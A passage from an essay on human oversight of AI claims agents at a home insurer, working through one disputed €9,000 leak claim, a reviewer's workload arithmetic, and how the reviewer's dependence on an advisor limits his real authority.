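| Hears customers' appeals | An outside ombudsman |

The AI Act may not cover this team, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims for home damage. The insurer could adopt the arrangement anyway.

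A customer claims €9,000 for a ruined kitchen floor. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. The agent infers from a photograph that the pipe had leaked for months, so it proposes refusing the claim. The software sends the file to Paul because of the amount, so Ines has no say in whether he sees it. Paul first gets the photographs, the policy and the customer's account, and records that he can't tell how long the pipe leaked. He then opens the agent's proposal and finally Ines's note. She writes that the agent relied on a single stain and that the inspector never looked behind the cabinet.

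Paul puts the refusal on hold and orders a second inspection. The claims manager, who wanted the case closed by the end of the month, can appeal to the panel, but the hold stays in place until the panel rules. The manager has no influence over Ines's or Paul's pay.

The insurer also has to give Paul enough time. If the agents propose 80 large refusals a week and he spends 20 minutes on each, they take him nearly 27 hours. Reading 40 randomly chosen smaller claims at ten minutes each takes about seven more. If the large refusals rise to 120 a week, they alone take 40 hours, and those he can't get to have to wait until the insurer finds a second person to decide them.

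Even then, Paul knows about the cabinet only because Ines told him. If she had come to see slow leaks as the handlers do, she might have written only that the stain was consistent with a slow leak. This would have been true, and Paul would have had no reason to think anything was missing from her note. He has the formal right to decide, but in such cases much of the real authority remains with her.

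The insurer can make Paul less dependent. He can read the 40 random claims without a note from Ines, and phone some of the inspectors and customers himself. The software can alert him when someone changes an agent's instructions. He will learn from the ombudsman's rulings about some of the refusals he should have stopped. The insurer can also move Ines to another team every year or two and keep Paul where he is, so that his knowledge of the agents isn't lost.

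Paul can't learn from any of this what the handlers say to one another about a claim. He depends on Ines for that, and the handlers may tell her less after the first refusal she helps to stop.
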